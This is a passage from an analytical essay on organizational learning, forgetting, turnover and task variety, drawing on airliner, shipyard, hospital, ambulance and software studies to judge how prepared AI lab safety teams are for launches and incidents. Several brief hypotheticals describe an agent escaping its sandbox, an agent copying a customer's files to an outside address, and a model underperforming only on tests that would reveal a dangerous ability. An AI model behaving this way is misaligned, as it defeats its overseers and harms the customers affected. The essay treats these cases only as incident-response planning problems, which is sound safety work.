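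Benkard was surprised that the spillover share was so low, because Lockheed built both variants in the same plants and, in the later years, with the same workers on a single line. His estimates imply that the first L-1011-500 took about 25 percent more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. He treats 70 percent as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over between entirely different aircraft.

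*Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) suggests that variety also slowed learning in the production of a newer aircraft, the F-35A, which its manufacturer builds alongside two other versions of the same airframe. Bongers estimated the F-35A's learning rate at about 9 percent, compared with about 14 percent for two other American fighters. Three types of aircraft are too few to show that the variants were responsible.

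### Other explanations for the rising hours

Benkard tested several other explanations for the rise in labour hours. A strike in 1977, the cost of speeding up or slowing down the line, and changes in wages and materials prices explained little once he allowed for forgetting. Lockheed might also have sold more aircraft because it had become efficient, rather than becoming efficient because it built more. To separate the two, Benkard used changes in output that he could trace to outside conditions, such as world economic growth and the price of oil.

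The most serious alternative to forgetting in Benkard's data is that building two variants at once made production harder. An ordinary learning curve fits almost as closely as the full forgetting model if every aircraft built after the introduction of the L-1011-500 gets a fixed penalty. Benkard rejects this explanation because a fixed penalty would raise labor hours once, after which practice should bring them down again. Instead, production of the L-1011-500 became steadily less efficient for about two years, while the number of variants stayed the same and output was increasing. Forgetting can produce this pattern if output is rising but still too low to replace the experience being lost.

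Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that Benkard's estimate of forgetting is too high because he lacked data on other causes of extra labor hours. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew how assembly lines were disrupted. Parts ran out, and airlines with grounded aircraft asked the manufacturer to take replacement parts from unfinished ones. If such disruptions become more common when a manufacturer increases production after a slow period, a model that omits them will count the extra hours as forgetting.

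The three economists added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to their model of the MD-80, and it tracked the actual costs closely without including organizational forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis) reports that they then applied the model to the L-1011 and found a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had. But they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a proxy.

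They also looked at costs around strikes at both companies, during which managers and supervisors filled in on the production line. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal, which they took as a sign that individual workers had forgotten a little but the organization had not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Benkard would also predict roughly this kind of small, temporary rise. On his estimates, Lockheed would lose about 12 percent of its experience stock in a three-month stoppage, and the next aircraft would take only about 8 percent more hours.

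The MD-80 results are harder to dismiss. They show that a manufacturer's costs can rise with output for reasons unrelated to forgetting, and that only someone with the shortage records would know. Benkard's statistical margin of error is narrow, equivalent to retaining about 57 to 66 percent of experience each year, but it doesn't account for causes missing from his model. His estimate that Lockheed retained 61 percent is probably too low.

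### The Liberty ships

Earlier estimates of forgetting were far higher than Benkard's. Argote, Beckman and Epple studied Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Benkard reports that the two earlier studies, this one and one of service franchises, put δ between 0.75 and 0.85 a month. At those rates, an organization that stopped work for a year would keep 3 to 14 percent of its experience.

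Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the case with data he had assembled from primary sources at the National Archives. He used the data to adjust for changes in what the yards were building, because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more labour for a while even if everybody remembers how to build the old one. His estimates of the rate of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

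Others describe Thompson's result less dramatically. In a passage quoted in kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month, a range that includes Benkard's 4 percent for Lockheed. The two descriptions are compatible if Thompson's estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero, but the difference matters in practice because a yard losing 6 percent a month would lose about half its knowledge in a year.

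*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) had already shown that estimates of the shipbuilders' learning rate change once researchers include new data on investment in the yards. Some of the improvement that others had credited to experience came with better equipment.

Some of it also came from lower quality. In a 1997 draft of that paper, Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures, which threatened the lives of its crew. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose substantially while quality fell. Labour hours alone would have shown a steep learning curve. This is the most direct evidence so far that an organization can get faster at a task while its product becomes more dangerous.

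### Why the estimates differ so much

Egelman and colleagues detected no forgetting at an overseas plant that makes high-technology hardware for an American company. Using about nine years of weekly data, they estimated that the plant kept 100.1 percent of its experience from one week to the next, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Benkard's δ is equivalent to about 99.1 percent a week, well outside that margin of error. The plant could have been losing some experience, but probably no more than about 14 percent a year, compared with 39 percent at Lockheed.

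Part of the disagreement comes from missing data. Thompson, and Kleiner and colleagues, estimated less forgetting once they accounted for factors that earlier researchers had not measured. Egelman and colleagues warn that in factories that make several products, workers may apply a habit from one product to another where it doesn't belong, and the lost productivity can look like forgetting. Benkard also estimated less forgetting when he allowed for differences between variants, with retention rising from 0.952 to 0.960. Better data tend to reduce the estimated rate of forgetting, so the highest estimates are the least reliable.

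Steady production can also hide forgetting. Benkard points out that if output never varies much, a curve with forgetting looks almost like an ordinary learning curve, except that hours level off above zero. He thinks this may be why earlier studies of military aircraft found no problem with Wright's curve. Demand at the electronics plant was growing, and the plant never had a long lull that might have exposed forgetting. But the narrow margin of error suggests that the data varied enough to detect a loss as large as Lockheed's.

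The organizations probably differed as well. Lockheed built about 20 aircraft a year, so some of its workers went a long time between repetitions of the same task. The electronics plant shipped millions of units over the decade. Its trainers also classed some steps as simple because a machine did most of the work, and a machine keeps its settings when production slows. In 1999 Benkard noted that the three industries in which researchers had documented forgetting (aircraft, ships and service franchises) were all labour-intensive, relied on learning by individual workers and had fairly high staff turnover.

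*Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989), a laboratory study, suggests that people may forget very little of a continuous skill, such as riding a bicycle, but a good deal of a procedure, such as operating a computer. An organization can lose experience both when its people forget and when they leave. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separated these two effects in data on ambulance companies.

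Egelman and colleagues list six studies that found significant forgetting and two that found little or none. This count is some evidence that organizations forget, but hardly any evidence of how fast they do.

### Monthly and yearly practice

Benkard's δ can still illustrate how forgetting would affect an organization that repeats a task at different intervals. Suppose one lab releases a model every month, every release is the same task, and the lab keeps 96 percent of its experience each month. Its stock of experience is equivalent to about 10 releases after a year and 16 after two, and eventually levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.96), or 25.

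Another lab releases a model once a year. Just before each release, last year's counts as 0.64 of a release, the one before that as 0.39, and older ones as even less, so the total levels off at about 1.6. After ten years and ten releases, this lab has less useful experience than a lab that has made two releases in the past two months. The monthly lab has made 12 times as many releases as the yearly lab and has about 15 times the stock of experience, because its releases are also more recent.

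Robinson counted twelve frontier launches at OpenAI over three and a half years. If they were evenly spaced, the stock of experience left at the end would be equivalent to between 5 and 6 launches, less than half the simple count.

These numbers depend heavily on δ, as the other estimates show.

| Share kept each month (δ) | Basis | Share left after a year | Stock with one release a month | Stock with one a year, just before the next |
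|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Low end of early estimates | 3% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | High end of early estimates | 14% | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.96 | Benkard, L-1011 | 61% | 25 | 1.6 |
| 1.00 | No forgetting | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

On the early estimates, a lab that released a model once a year would be practically a beginner every time. If there is no forgetting, only the number of releases matters, however far apart they are. None of these studies shows where a safety team would fall between these two cases. Benkard's parameter describes how well one company retained its experience of assembling one type of airliner. A safety team's saved jailbreaks and classifiers don't fade the way a worker's skill does, but its judgement about ambiguous alerts may, especially if real alerts are rare.

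Benkard used his model to estimate how many hours Lockheed would have needed per aircraft at different production rates. If it had built a single variant at a steady 20 a year, the average would have been about 374,000 hours. At 40 a year for half as many years, it would have built the same number of aircraft at an average of about 325,000 hours, or 13 percent less. On an ordinary learning curve, the faster pace would have saved nothing. This supports practising often, but the simulation counts only hours and leaves out mistakes that workers might make in a hurry.

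The argument also depends on practising the right task. If the monthly lab's releases are small updates to a chat model, its stock of 25 is experience with small updates. Suppose 5 percent of that experience carries over to containing an autonomous agent that has escaped its sandbox. The lab then has a stock of 1.25 for that emergency. A lab that rehearses the emergency once a year has a stock of 1.6, and it can rehearse in a test environment without releasing anything.

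## Team familiarity and staff turnover

Benkard's model treats experience as a stock belonging to the whole company, so a launch in March adds the same amount whether the people who ran it still work there in September or have all left. Whether that is realistic depends on where the experience is held. If most of it is in tools and procedures, as it seemed to be in the car plant where a new shift began close to the old shift's defect rate, a lab can lose people without losing much experience. If most of it is in individuals, the lab loses it when they leave, and a rival can gain it by hiring them. Much of it may also lie in how well people know one another's work, and reassigning staff can destroy that familiarity even if nobody resigns.

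### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Some freelance heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital during the same months. If a surgeon's skill didn't depend on where she worked, ten more operations at one hospital should also help her patients at another.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied bypass operations in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. They measured quality by how many patients died, adjusting for how ill they were beforehand. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations she had recently done there, but those she had done elsewhere made no significant difference.

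The surgeons Huckman and Pisano studied already knew how to do a bypass. Further practice seems to have improved how well they worked with a particular hospital's staff, equipment and habits. Huckman and Pisano thought this familiarity was the likely explanation, though they called their evidence preliminary. Surgeons may also send more of their patients to the hospital where they already get better results. If so, some of the apparent benefit of volume would exist because better results led to higher volume.

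A later study suggests that familiarity may do little to reduce deaths. Huesch (2011), in *Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes*, examined all 12,983 adult admissions for bypass surgery alone in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2004. The pairing of a particular surgeon with a particular hospital made a small but meaningful difference to what happened during the operation, which drugs patients took home and where they went afterwards. But differences between patients and between hospitals accounted for almost all the variation in deaths. This doesn't contradict Huckman and Pisano, who studied what happened as a surgeon's volume changed, while Huesch studied lasting differences between pairings.

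An evaluator who changes labs is in a similar position to the surgeon. She still knows how to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, but she doesn't yet know which of the new lab's logs are incomplete, which engineer understands the classifier, or how strong her evidence has to be before anyone will delay a launch.

### Experience of working together

*Individual Experience and Experience Working Together* (Reagans, Argote and Brooks, 2005) separates three kinds of experience among teams that replaced hips and knees at a teaching hospital. Individual experience makes each person more proficient, the hospital's total experience gives people more knowledge to draw on, and a team's experience together makes its members better at coordinating. Each kind contributed to how quickly teams finished, after the researchers controlled for the other two. So a hospital with skilled people and plenty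 of accumulated knowledge could still gain by keeping its teams together.

Software development is closer to what a lab does. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied project teams at an Indian software services firm. *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier version of the paper, identifies the firm as Wipro and puts the sample at 1,015 teams. Membership changed from project to project, and people also changed roles, for example when the firm promoted a junior member.

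Years in a particular role and team familiarity both predicted how well a team performed, but years at the firm did not do so consistently. Huckman and colleagues measured familiarity as the average number of times each member had worked with every other member. A manager with ten years at the company might therefore add less to a project than one with three years in the role.

Familiarity is a property of pairs, so when people leave, a team loses a larger share of its familiarity than of its members. Suppose ten evaluators have all worked on the same four launches. They form 45 pairs, each of which has worked together four times. If a newcomer replaces one evaluator, 10% of the team changes, but nine of the 45 pairs, or 20%, start again from zero.

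| Evaluators replaced, out of ten | Original members left | Team familiarity left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 47% |
| 5 | 50% | 22% |

The table would look the same if the replacements each had twenty years of experience, or if the people they replaced had moved to another floor of the same building. Fast hiring also lowers familiarity, even when the team loses no experience. If the team doubles from 10 to 20 and nobody leaves, only 45 of its 190 pairs have worked together before, so average familiarity falls by about three-quarters.

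Performance may fall less steeply than the measure, because the ten original members of the enlarged team can still call each other and some pairs matter much more than others. Staats (2012), in *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, used data from a large Indian software company and found that familiarity helped significantly more when people had gained it in the same location. A manager's familiarity with her staff also had different effects from the staff's familiarity with one another.

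It is hard to tell from ordinary company data whether familiarity causes good performance, because managers often keep successful teams together and break up struggling ones. Good performance may therefore also lead to familiarity.

The hospital evidence has also become less consistent. *The Impact of Surgical Team Familiarity on Length of Procedure* (2020) reports inconsistent relationships across procedures, team members and sites, and suggests that familiarity between certain pairs may matter more for certain operations. In research led by Stanford Health Care and summarized by OR Manager (2023), hip replacements took about 20 minutes longer in the operating room when the circulating nurse changed during the case. But longer operations are more likely to run into a shift change, so some of the delay may have caused the change of nurse. Knee replacements were quicker when the surgeon had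 a preferred anaesthesiologist, while hip replacements took about 26 minutes longer when the surgeon's preferred equipment vendor was there. Either familiarity doesn't always speed up surgery, or surgeons ask for that vendor in harder cases.

There is fairly good evidence that teams work faster and do better on software projects when their members have experience working together, but much less evidence that this experience reduces harm.

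### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

None of these studies measures how much an organization loses when somebody leaves. That requires data on individual workers over time, and most studies of forgetting have had only company totals.

Brachet and David had records of about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, with identifiers for each paramedic. They used the whole period to reconstruct each paramedic's experience, and the years from 2001 to measure performance. They measured performance as the time from when the crew was alerted to when the patient arrived at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

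Ambulances suit this question because the dispatcher sends whichever crew is near and available. Patients don't choose their paramedic, so experienced paramedics can't look good by attracting easier cases. The researchers also found that a paramedic's experience did not predict how long the dispatcher took to alert the crew, which a paramedic can't affect.

They then split the experience stock into parts. Leaving out an adjustment for newcomers, the formula is:

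company's experience = δ × past experience of people who stayed + γ × past experience of people who left + recent runs

Here δ is the retention share from Benkard's model, but it is quarterly and covers only the experience of people who are still there, while γ is the same share for people who have left. If experience were stored only in procedures and equipment, δ and γ would be equal.

| Whose experience | Share kept each quarter | Share left after a year |
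|---|---|---|
| People who stayed | 77% | 35% |
| People who left | 37% | 2% |
| Everyone, without separating the two | 70% | 24% |

If the quarterly loss continued at the same rate, a company would have almost nothing left of a former paramedic's experience a year after she left. Over the same year, it would also lose nearly two-thirds of the experience of the paramedics who stayed, which is much faster than Benkard's estimate for Lockheed.

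Brachet and David attribute about 62 percent of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills. They assume that a complete beginner replaces an average paramedic, so a company that hires veterans might lose less to turnover.

Skills may fade with time or because other work interferes with them. Each additional day since a paramedic's last trauma run added about one second to the next trauma run. Practice on medical calls, such as strokes, had no detectable benefit on trauma calls, and there were some signs that it interfered with what paramedics retained from trauma work.

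Turnover rates were a poor guide to how much experience the companies had lost. When Brachet and David added hiring and departure rates to their model, and allowed for differences between areas, the rates had little or no clear effect. They suggest this is because the rates don't reflect who leaves. If one company replaces a veteran paramedic and an otherwise identical company replaces a relative beginner, both record the same turnover, but the first loses far more experience. Earlier researchers who had only these rates may therefore have underestimated the harm turnover does.

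Even with losses this large, the effect on run times was modest. The estimates imply that doubling a paramedic's experience shortened a run by about 2.5 percent, or just under a minute. A paramedic who lost three-quarters of her experience would take about two minutes longer. That delay can matter to someone who is bleeding, but she would still be much faster than a beginner. Mississippi did not collect the hospital data that would show whether more patients died.

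The 62 percent shouldn't be applied to an AI lab either. A paramedic and a driver work mostly apart from the company's other staff, in an industry with low pay, dangerous conditions and high turnover. Brachet and David warn that their results may not generalize to work that depends on joint production. When an investigator leaves, a lab can keep their notes, tests and code, but an ambulance company can't keep a departing paramedic's judgement of a road accident. But a lab's staff depend more on one another, so departures may disrupt their coordination more than they would an ambulance crew's.

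### When turnover does little damage, or some good

Ton and Huckman studied 268 stores of one American retail chain over four years and found that stores with higher turnover generally had lower profit margins and worse customer service. Turnover did much less damage in stores that followed the chain's procedures closely, as one would expect if written procedures replace some of what departing workers knew. However, this finding comes from shelving and selling, where managers can specify most of the job in advance.

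New evaluators can probably learn routine safety work, such as rerunning old jailbreaks, from written instructions. They will find it harder to learn from a document how worried to be about a strange result that fits none of the tests.

Newcomers can also bring knowledge the organization lacks. In 1991 James March published a simulation in which employees learned from an organization's shared beliefs, and the organization updated those beliefs to match its best-informed employees. New recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to duplicate what the organization already believed. When the environment kept changing, some turnover kept the organization's knowledge from becoming outdated, but very high turnover left too little time for anyone to learn.

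A simulation can show only that this is possible, but the worry is plausible for labs because the models they test keep changing. A team that has been through four smooth launches together may have stopped asking why it skips a certain test. A newcomer who asks is useful even if she is slower at everything else. In a related study of software projects, *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams*, Huckman and Staats (2011) found that teams coped better with changes in the task when their individual members were less specialized. But a lab can get varied experience without turnover by rotating or training its existing staff.

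Turnover can also spread lessons between labs. An investigator who has handled a serious incident at one company takes some of that knowledge to her next employer, including parts the first company would never publish, so the industry loses less than the first company does. Huckman and Pisano's study of surgeons suggests that she may be less effective at first, because she has to learn how the new company works.

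### Safety staff at frontier labs

Public information about safety staffing mostly covers individual moves and reorganizations, and much of it concerns OpenAI. In 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much more capable than people, and its AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage had advised before he left.

In September 2025, OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who worked on how its models respond to people, into the larger group that continues training models after their initial training. In February 2026, it confirmed that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and the other members moved to different parts of the company. OpenAI described this as routine reorganization.

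These two changes probably affected team familiarity differently. People who move into a larger department together can keep working together, while those who scatter across a company lose much of that contact. Not every team with "alignment" in its name is part of launch safety, either. Explaining a mission is valuable, but it is a different job from testing a model or shutting down an abusive account.

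OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads work on the Preparedness Framework, has a more direct bearing on launches. Aleksander Madry held the job until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the work after him, became the company's head of recruiting in 2025. Altman advertised for a new head in December 2025 and announced in February 2026 that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

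Madry and Quiñonero Candela stayed at OpenAI when they changed jobs, so a count of resignations would have missed both moves. If the results from Wipro apply, the moves still lost useful experience in the role, because years in a role predicted performance there better than years at the company. It is unknown whether the moves affected any launch. Former heads can advise their successors, and the team below them may have been stable throughout.

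Labs have also lost senior safety staff. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026. The next month Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned and published his letter to colleagues. That autumn David Robinson left OpenAI after overseeing the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

Robinson's case shows how little one can infer from a departure. OpenAI lost someone with a great deal of experience in a role directly relevant to launches, but outsiders don't know how many of his colleagues worked on the same reports, how much of the process they had written down, or how long his successor had worked alongside him. His reasons for leaving are evidence about conditions at the company, which is a separate question from what it can still do without him.

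No frontier lab appears to publish a turnover rate for its safety staff. Calculating one would require a consistent definition of safety staff, headcounts at the start and end of each period, and a separate count of internal transfers. A list of well-known departures can't substitute for this rate because it leaves out the people who stay. It is also likely to be incomplete, because journalists report on a team leader who resigns in protest but are unlikely to notice an experienced fraud investigator who leaves for a bank.

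Information about hiring is no better. In September 2025 Anthropic said it planned to triple its workforce outside the United States that year, but this covered all kinds of staff. If its safety teams grew at a similar rate, most of their members would have been new to one another, even if nobody had left.

The ambulance study suggests that even an accurate turnover rate would leave out the most useful information. A lab could instead report what share of the people working on a launch had worked on the previous one in the same role, and how often the members of each team had worked together. It could calculate both from staffing records without naming anyone. Outsiders would then have some idea whether most of the people running a lab's twelfth launch had worked on earlier ones.

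## Practice on related and unrelated tasks

Knowing how many members of a launch team worked on the previous launch is useful only if both launches involved similar work. A team that has become good at one job may be little better than a new team at another.

Several studies have found that people improve faster at a task when they mix in other tasks, provided the tasks are related. This contrasts with the case for specialization made by the management scholar Wickham Skinner, who in 1974 recommended the "focused factory", which does a few things often and so learns quickly. By that reasoning, everything else a safety team does during a launch would take time from its most important work.

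### One game or two

Schilling, Vidal and colleagues (2003), in *Learning by Doing Something Else*, compared groups of students playing computer games. Some groups specialized in one game, some played related games, and some played unrelated ones. The groups that played related games learned significantly faster than the others. The groups that specialized and those that played unrelated games did not differ significantly.

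Unrelated games did not help, so variety probably did not help mainly by relieving boredom. Schilling and colleagues suggest that players either gained an insight from one related game that helped with the other, or absorbed a principle common to both without being able to state it. A player who faces a similar problem under two sets of rules can compare her solutions and see which parts depend on the rules.

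This experiment measured how fast groups improved at games they were already practising. A lab also needs to know whether practice prepares its staff for something they have never done. Gorman and Goldstone (2022) tested this with a simple projectile-launching task. People who trained under varied conditions did better on later transfer tests than people who trained under constant conditions. The results fit a model in which varied practice leads people to apply what they have learned to a wider range of new cases.

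Similarly, the Beckman Institute's *Variety is the spice of learning, memory study suggests* (2024) reports that varied practice prepared older adults for a new memory task better than repetition did. These tasks are far simpler than deciding whether to shut down a model, but the results support the idea that varied practice helps with unfamiliar work.

### Software developers

In *Learning from Experience in Software Development* (2007), Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa studied developers individually, in groups and in larger organizational units. Individuals gained most from experience with the system they were changing. Groups and organizational units gained more from experience with a range of related systems. Experience with unrelated systems helped least at every level.

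One possible reason is that an individual fixing a fault needs to know one piece of code in detail, while a group also has to predict how the fix will affect everything connected to that code. If safety work is similar, a lab could let one evaluator specialize in biology and another in autonomous agents, as long as the team as a whole has varied experience.

Individuals can benefit from some variety too. Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, analysed 5,711 software maintenance tasks by 88 people. Specialization raised productivity, but the effect of variety depended on how much people had, and too much could impede learning. Lapré describes an earlier version of this research, in which variety raised productivity in the long term, although the effort of learning new tasks could lower it at first.

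The evidence on whole organizations is mixed. In a study of 27 regions of the Dutch postal service, those with a more varied range of related products learned faster. Lapré also reports that when airlines were compared on customer dissatisfaction, the average specialist learned no faster than the average generalist, but the best specialist learned faster than the best generalist.

None of these studies measures harm. The best evidence that variety makes an organization safer is still Haunschild and Sullivan's research on airline accidents, which examined variety in the causes of accidents rather than in the work.

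### A Japanese bank

The benefit of variety may also take time to appear. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) studied 111 workers who processed home loan applications at Shinsei Bank in Japan. The work had 17 stages, such as typing in an applicant's details or requesting a credit report, and the average task took 2.74 minutes. The data covered 598,393 tasks over two and a half years.

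A computer system assigned the work, often moving people to whichever stage had a backlog. The researchers found no sign that some workers consistently got more variety in a day than others. It is therefore unlikely that variety looked useful only because managers gave their best people more varied work.

Within a single day, specialization led to faster work. The researchers estimated that someone who did one type of task all day would finish her hundredth task about 3.7 percent faster than average, compared with about 2.3 percent for someone who divided her day equally among four types.

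Across many days, variety improved speed more than specialization did. The researchers projected that, of two workers who each completed 100 tasks a day until they reached 10,000, the one with four kinds of task would work 23 percent faster than the one with a single kind. Specialized experience helped more at first, but its benefit faded sooner, and after enough repetitions workers began to slow down.

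The 23 percent is an estimate from a statistical model, not a comparison of two actual groups of workers. The data also can't show how much of the gain came from learning. Workers with varied tasks may have applied a method from one stage to another, or they may just have been less bored. Part of the gain did come from workers getting better at switching. The first task after a change of stage took longer, but this delay shrank as workers gained experience with switching, at least up to a point.

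The single-day result conflicts with the game experiment, in which related variety helped within one day. Staats and Gino point out that the students were new to their games, played in teams, enjoyed the activity and had time to reflect. The bank's workers were doing a familiar job alone, on a busy day.

A launch is busy, like the bank, and requires people to learn something new together, like the game. Evaluators could reasonably compromise by concentrating on one kind of task during a launch and changing tasks between launches. This is a cautious guess, because Staats and Gino studied routine data entry and exclude scientists' and surgeons' work from their argument. Their results also concern only speed, because quality at the bank was high and varied little.

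### What makes tasks related

These studies don't define relatedness in a way that a lab could use. Schilling and colleagues compared whole games, and the two software studies compared parts of a program. Staats and Gino treated all 17 stages as related because they served the same product and involved entering or checking data on a computer. They left the question of which similarities matter to later researchers.

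*Learning Effects of Domain, Technology, and Customer Knowledge in Information Systems Development* separates three things a software team can learn about from a project: the customer, the technology and the subject the software deals with. Two projects can have the same customer but use different technology.

For safety work, it makes sense to judge two tasks by how far they share four things:

- the causes of failure, such as a malicious user, a software fault or a model pursuing its task too aggressively;
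- the signals staff have to read, such as conversations, records of an agent's actions or reports from outside;
- the decisions staff have to make, such as whether to ban an account, stop a model or warn someone;
- the tools they use, such as classifiers, logs and controls for shutting a system down.

A lab should compare the old and new tasks before it knows how the new one went. If it calls them related only after finding that practice carried over, it can't use their relatedness to explain that result.

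Surface resemblance between two tasks is a poor guide to whether practice on one builds skill at the other. Two problems can both go to the "incident response" team and appear on the same screen but require different skills. In an electronics plant, Egelman and colleagues found no significant transfer of knowledge between the main product family and other products that differed widely in shape and use, even though the company made them all in the same facility.

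Tasks that look different can also be closely related. An evaluator may notice that a model does badly only on tests that would reveal a dangerous ability. A fraud investigator may notice that a customer has split one forbidden request into thirty harmless ones. Both have to find a pattern that no single record would reveal and decide whether the model or customer is hiding something.

### When an old habit makes things worse

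Habits learned on an old task can hurt performance on a new one. This is called negative transfer, and it happened when Philip Morris applied its beer strategy to 7-Up.

In 1949, the psychologist Charles Osgood offered the explanation that practice helps when a new situation resembles an old one and requires the same response. If the situation looks the same but requires a different response, the old response interferes. A British driver who rents a car in France knows how to drive, but at a junction she may look the wrong way first out of habit.

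The bank's workers slowed down when they changed tasks because they needed time to adjust, but a person experiencing negative transfer may act quickly and confidently and still be wrong. A lab that measured only response times might count negative transfer as an improvement.

Suppose traffic rises suddenly on launch day. At earlier launches this meant that the product was popular, and engineers responded by adding servers. This time an agent is copying a customer's files to an outside address. The engineers see the same signal and have the same tools, but the right decision is different, because adding servers would help the agent copy the files faster. An experienced engineer may still add them, whereas a newcomer might ask what is causing the traffic.

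Adding up the four kinds of similarity is therefore a poor way to measure how well staff are prepared. A task that has the same signals and tools as a familiar one but requires a different decision can be more dangerous than an entirely unfamiliar task, because staff may mistake it for routine work.

Varied practice may reduce this danger if it includes cases that look alike but need different responses, because engineers who see the same answer in every exercise will mostly learn that answer. For example, they could practise with a dozen traffic surges, a few of which come from an agent copying files, and have to identify the cause before they choose a remedy.

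### From launch problems to more dangerous ones

The table below compares four common experiences during a launch with two higher-stakes tasks. Its judgements are inferred from the studies above, none of which measured transfer between these tasks.

| Launch experience | An agent acting outside its instructions | Suspected help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation at scale | Shared: sorting through flagged records. Not shared: the model may be at fault instead of a user, and staff must decide whether to stop a system. | Shared: looking for malicious users, and the tools for reviewing accounts. Not shared: judging the danger takes expertise in biology, and a ban can't undo what the person has learned. |
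| Jailbreak repair | Shared: classifiers, and tools for replaying what happened. Not shared: there may be no attacker, and staff have to contain the agent before they repair anything. | Shared: the cause, if the user relied on a jailbreak. Not shared: finding out who used it, what they obtained and whom to warn. |
| Outage | Shared: alerts, staff on call and controls for shutting systems down. Not shared: the priority is to keep the agent stopped, not to restore service. | Shared: knowing whom to call. Not shared: almost everything else, since the service may be working normally. |
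| Leak of user data | Shared: tracing access through logs, revoking passwords and notifying victims. Not shared: the agent may change its behaviour while staff investigate. | Shared: preserving evidence and deciding whom to notify. Not shared: judging the user's intentions and how useful the model's answers were. |

On this reasoning, handling a data leak is the best preparation of the four for handling an agent that has broken into another company's systems, because staff have to make several of the same decisions, including what to cut off and whom to tell. An outage lets staff practice with some of the same controls, but it is the most likely of the four to cause negative transfer. Engineers who have learned to restore a service as fast as possible might restart an agent before they understand what it did, or erase the records they need to find out.

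No single experience in the table comes close to preparing a lab for a case where its model is suspected of helping with a biological weapon. Moderation and jailbreak repair each cover part of the work, but staff don't learn from either one how to tell a dangerous laboratory question from an ordinary one.

These comparisons depend on the task, not on whether the public has access to the model. A planned exercise in which an agent tries to leave a sandbox can involve the same causes, signals, decisions and tools as a real escape, but it won't reproduce the pressure of knowing that other people's systems are at risk.

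Even a great many related cases don't make up for the parts of a task that nobody has practised. Suppose a new team takes 100 minutes to contain an escaped agent, with 40 minutes spent sorting through flagged records and 60 spent deciding what to shut down and shutting it down. Suppose also that every moderation case counts as full practice at sorting records, and that both parts follow Wright's 20 percent curve.

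After 1,000 moderation cases, the sorting takes about 4 minutes, so the team needs about 64 minutes in total. Rehearsing the shutdown once would save 12 minutes, while another 9,000 cases would save about 2.

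## What carries over to a new product generation

Staff can know a task well and still have to relearn part of it when the product changes. Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of Lockheed's experience with one version of an airliner carried over to another version. AI labs change their models far more often than Lockheed changed its aircraft, so they may have to relearn part of the work repeatedly.

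### Five generations in one plant

The electronics plant where Egelman and colleagues detected no forgetting made five generations of its main product between 2001 and 2011. Customers expected an improved version every 6 to 18 months, but the company kept making and selling the older ones, much as AI labs keep older models available. All five generations were similar in size, shape and purpose, but the newer ones had different components and could do more.

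The plant also made 14 other kinds of product in smaller quantities, the largest nine times the size of the main product. It customized thousands of items for individual buyers, who might want a different performance specification, an extra test or a label in another place.

To measure how many generations the plant was making at once, the researchers calculated an index from 461 weeks of shipments:

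overlap = 1 − Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is generation i's share of that week's main-product output. The index is 0 when the plant makes only one generation, 0.5 when it makes two in equal amounts and 0.75 when it makes four in equal amounts. It rose from 0 to 0.5 between 2005 and 2006 and later reached 0.75. After the researchers adjusted for the number of workers, total past output and the rest of the product mix, the full rise from 0 to 0.75 was associated with about 43 percent more output.

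Other kinds of variety were associated with lower productivity. A 10 percent increase in custom versions per unit of the main product went with about 2 percent less output from the same workforce. Weeks with a larger share of the 14 other products also tended to be less productive, but that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

Customization could also have misled the managers about learning, because it made the plant's rate of learning seem to decline as experience grew. When the researchers accounted for customization, the decline disappeared, and each doubling of past output let the same workforce produce about 22 percent more throughout the period.

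Managers might have scheduled several generations together in weeks when production was already going well. The researchers checked this by using the mix of incoming orders, which customers decided, and the result held up. The overlap index mostly rose and stayed high, which is a harder problem because any other lasting improvement that began in 2005 or 2006 could account for part of the 43 percent.

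These figures come from the 2013 working paper. The abstract of the journal version, *Learning by Doing in Multiproduct Manufacturing* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2017), gives the same main findings, including no significant transfer to or from the other products.

### Old products taught the plant about new ones

The researchers then estimated how much experience moved between products, using a formula much like Benkard's, except that the spillover share could differ by direction. Their first model kept the share constant throughout a product's life. Their final model separated a new generation's first year from later years and set the other shares to zero, because none was significant once the first year had its own estimate.

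| Direction of transfer | First model | Final model |
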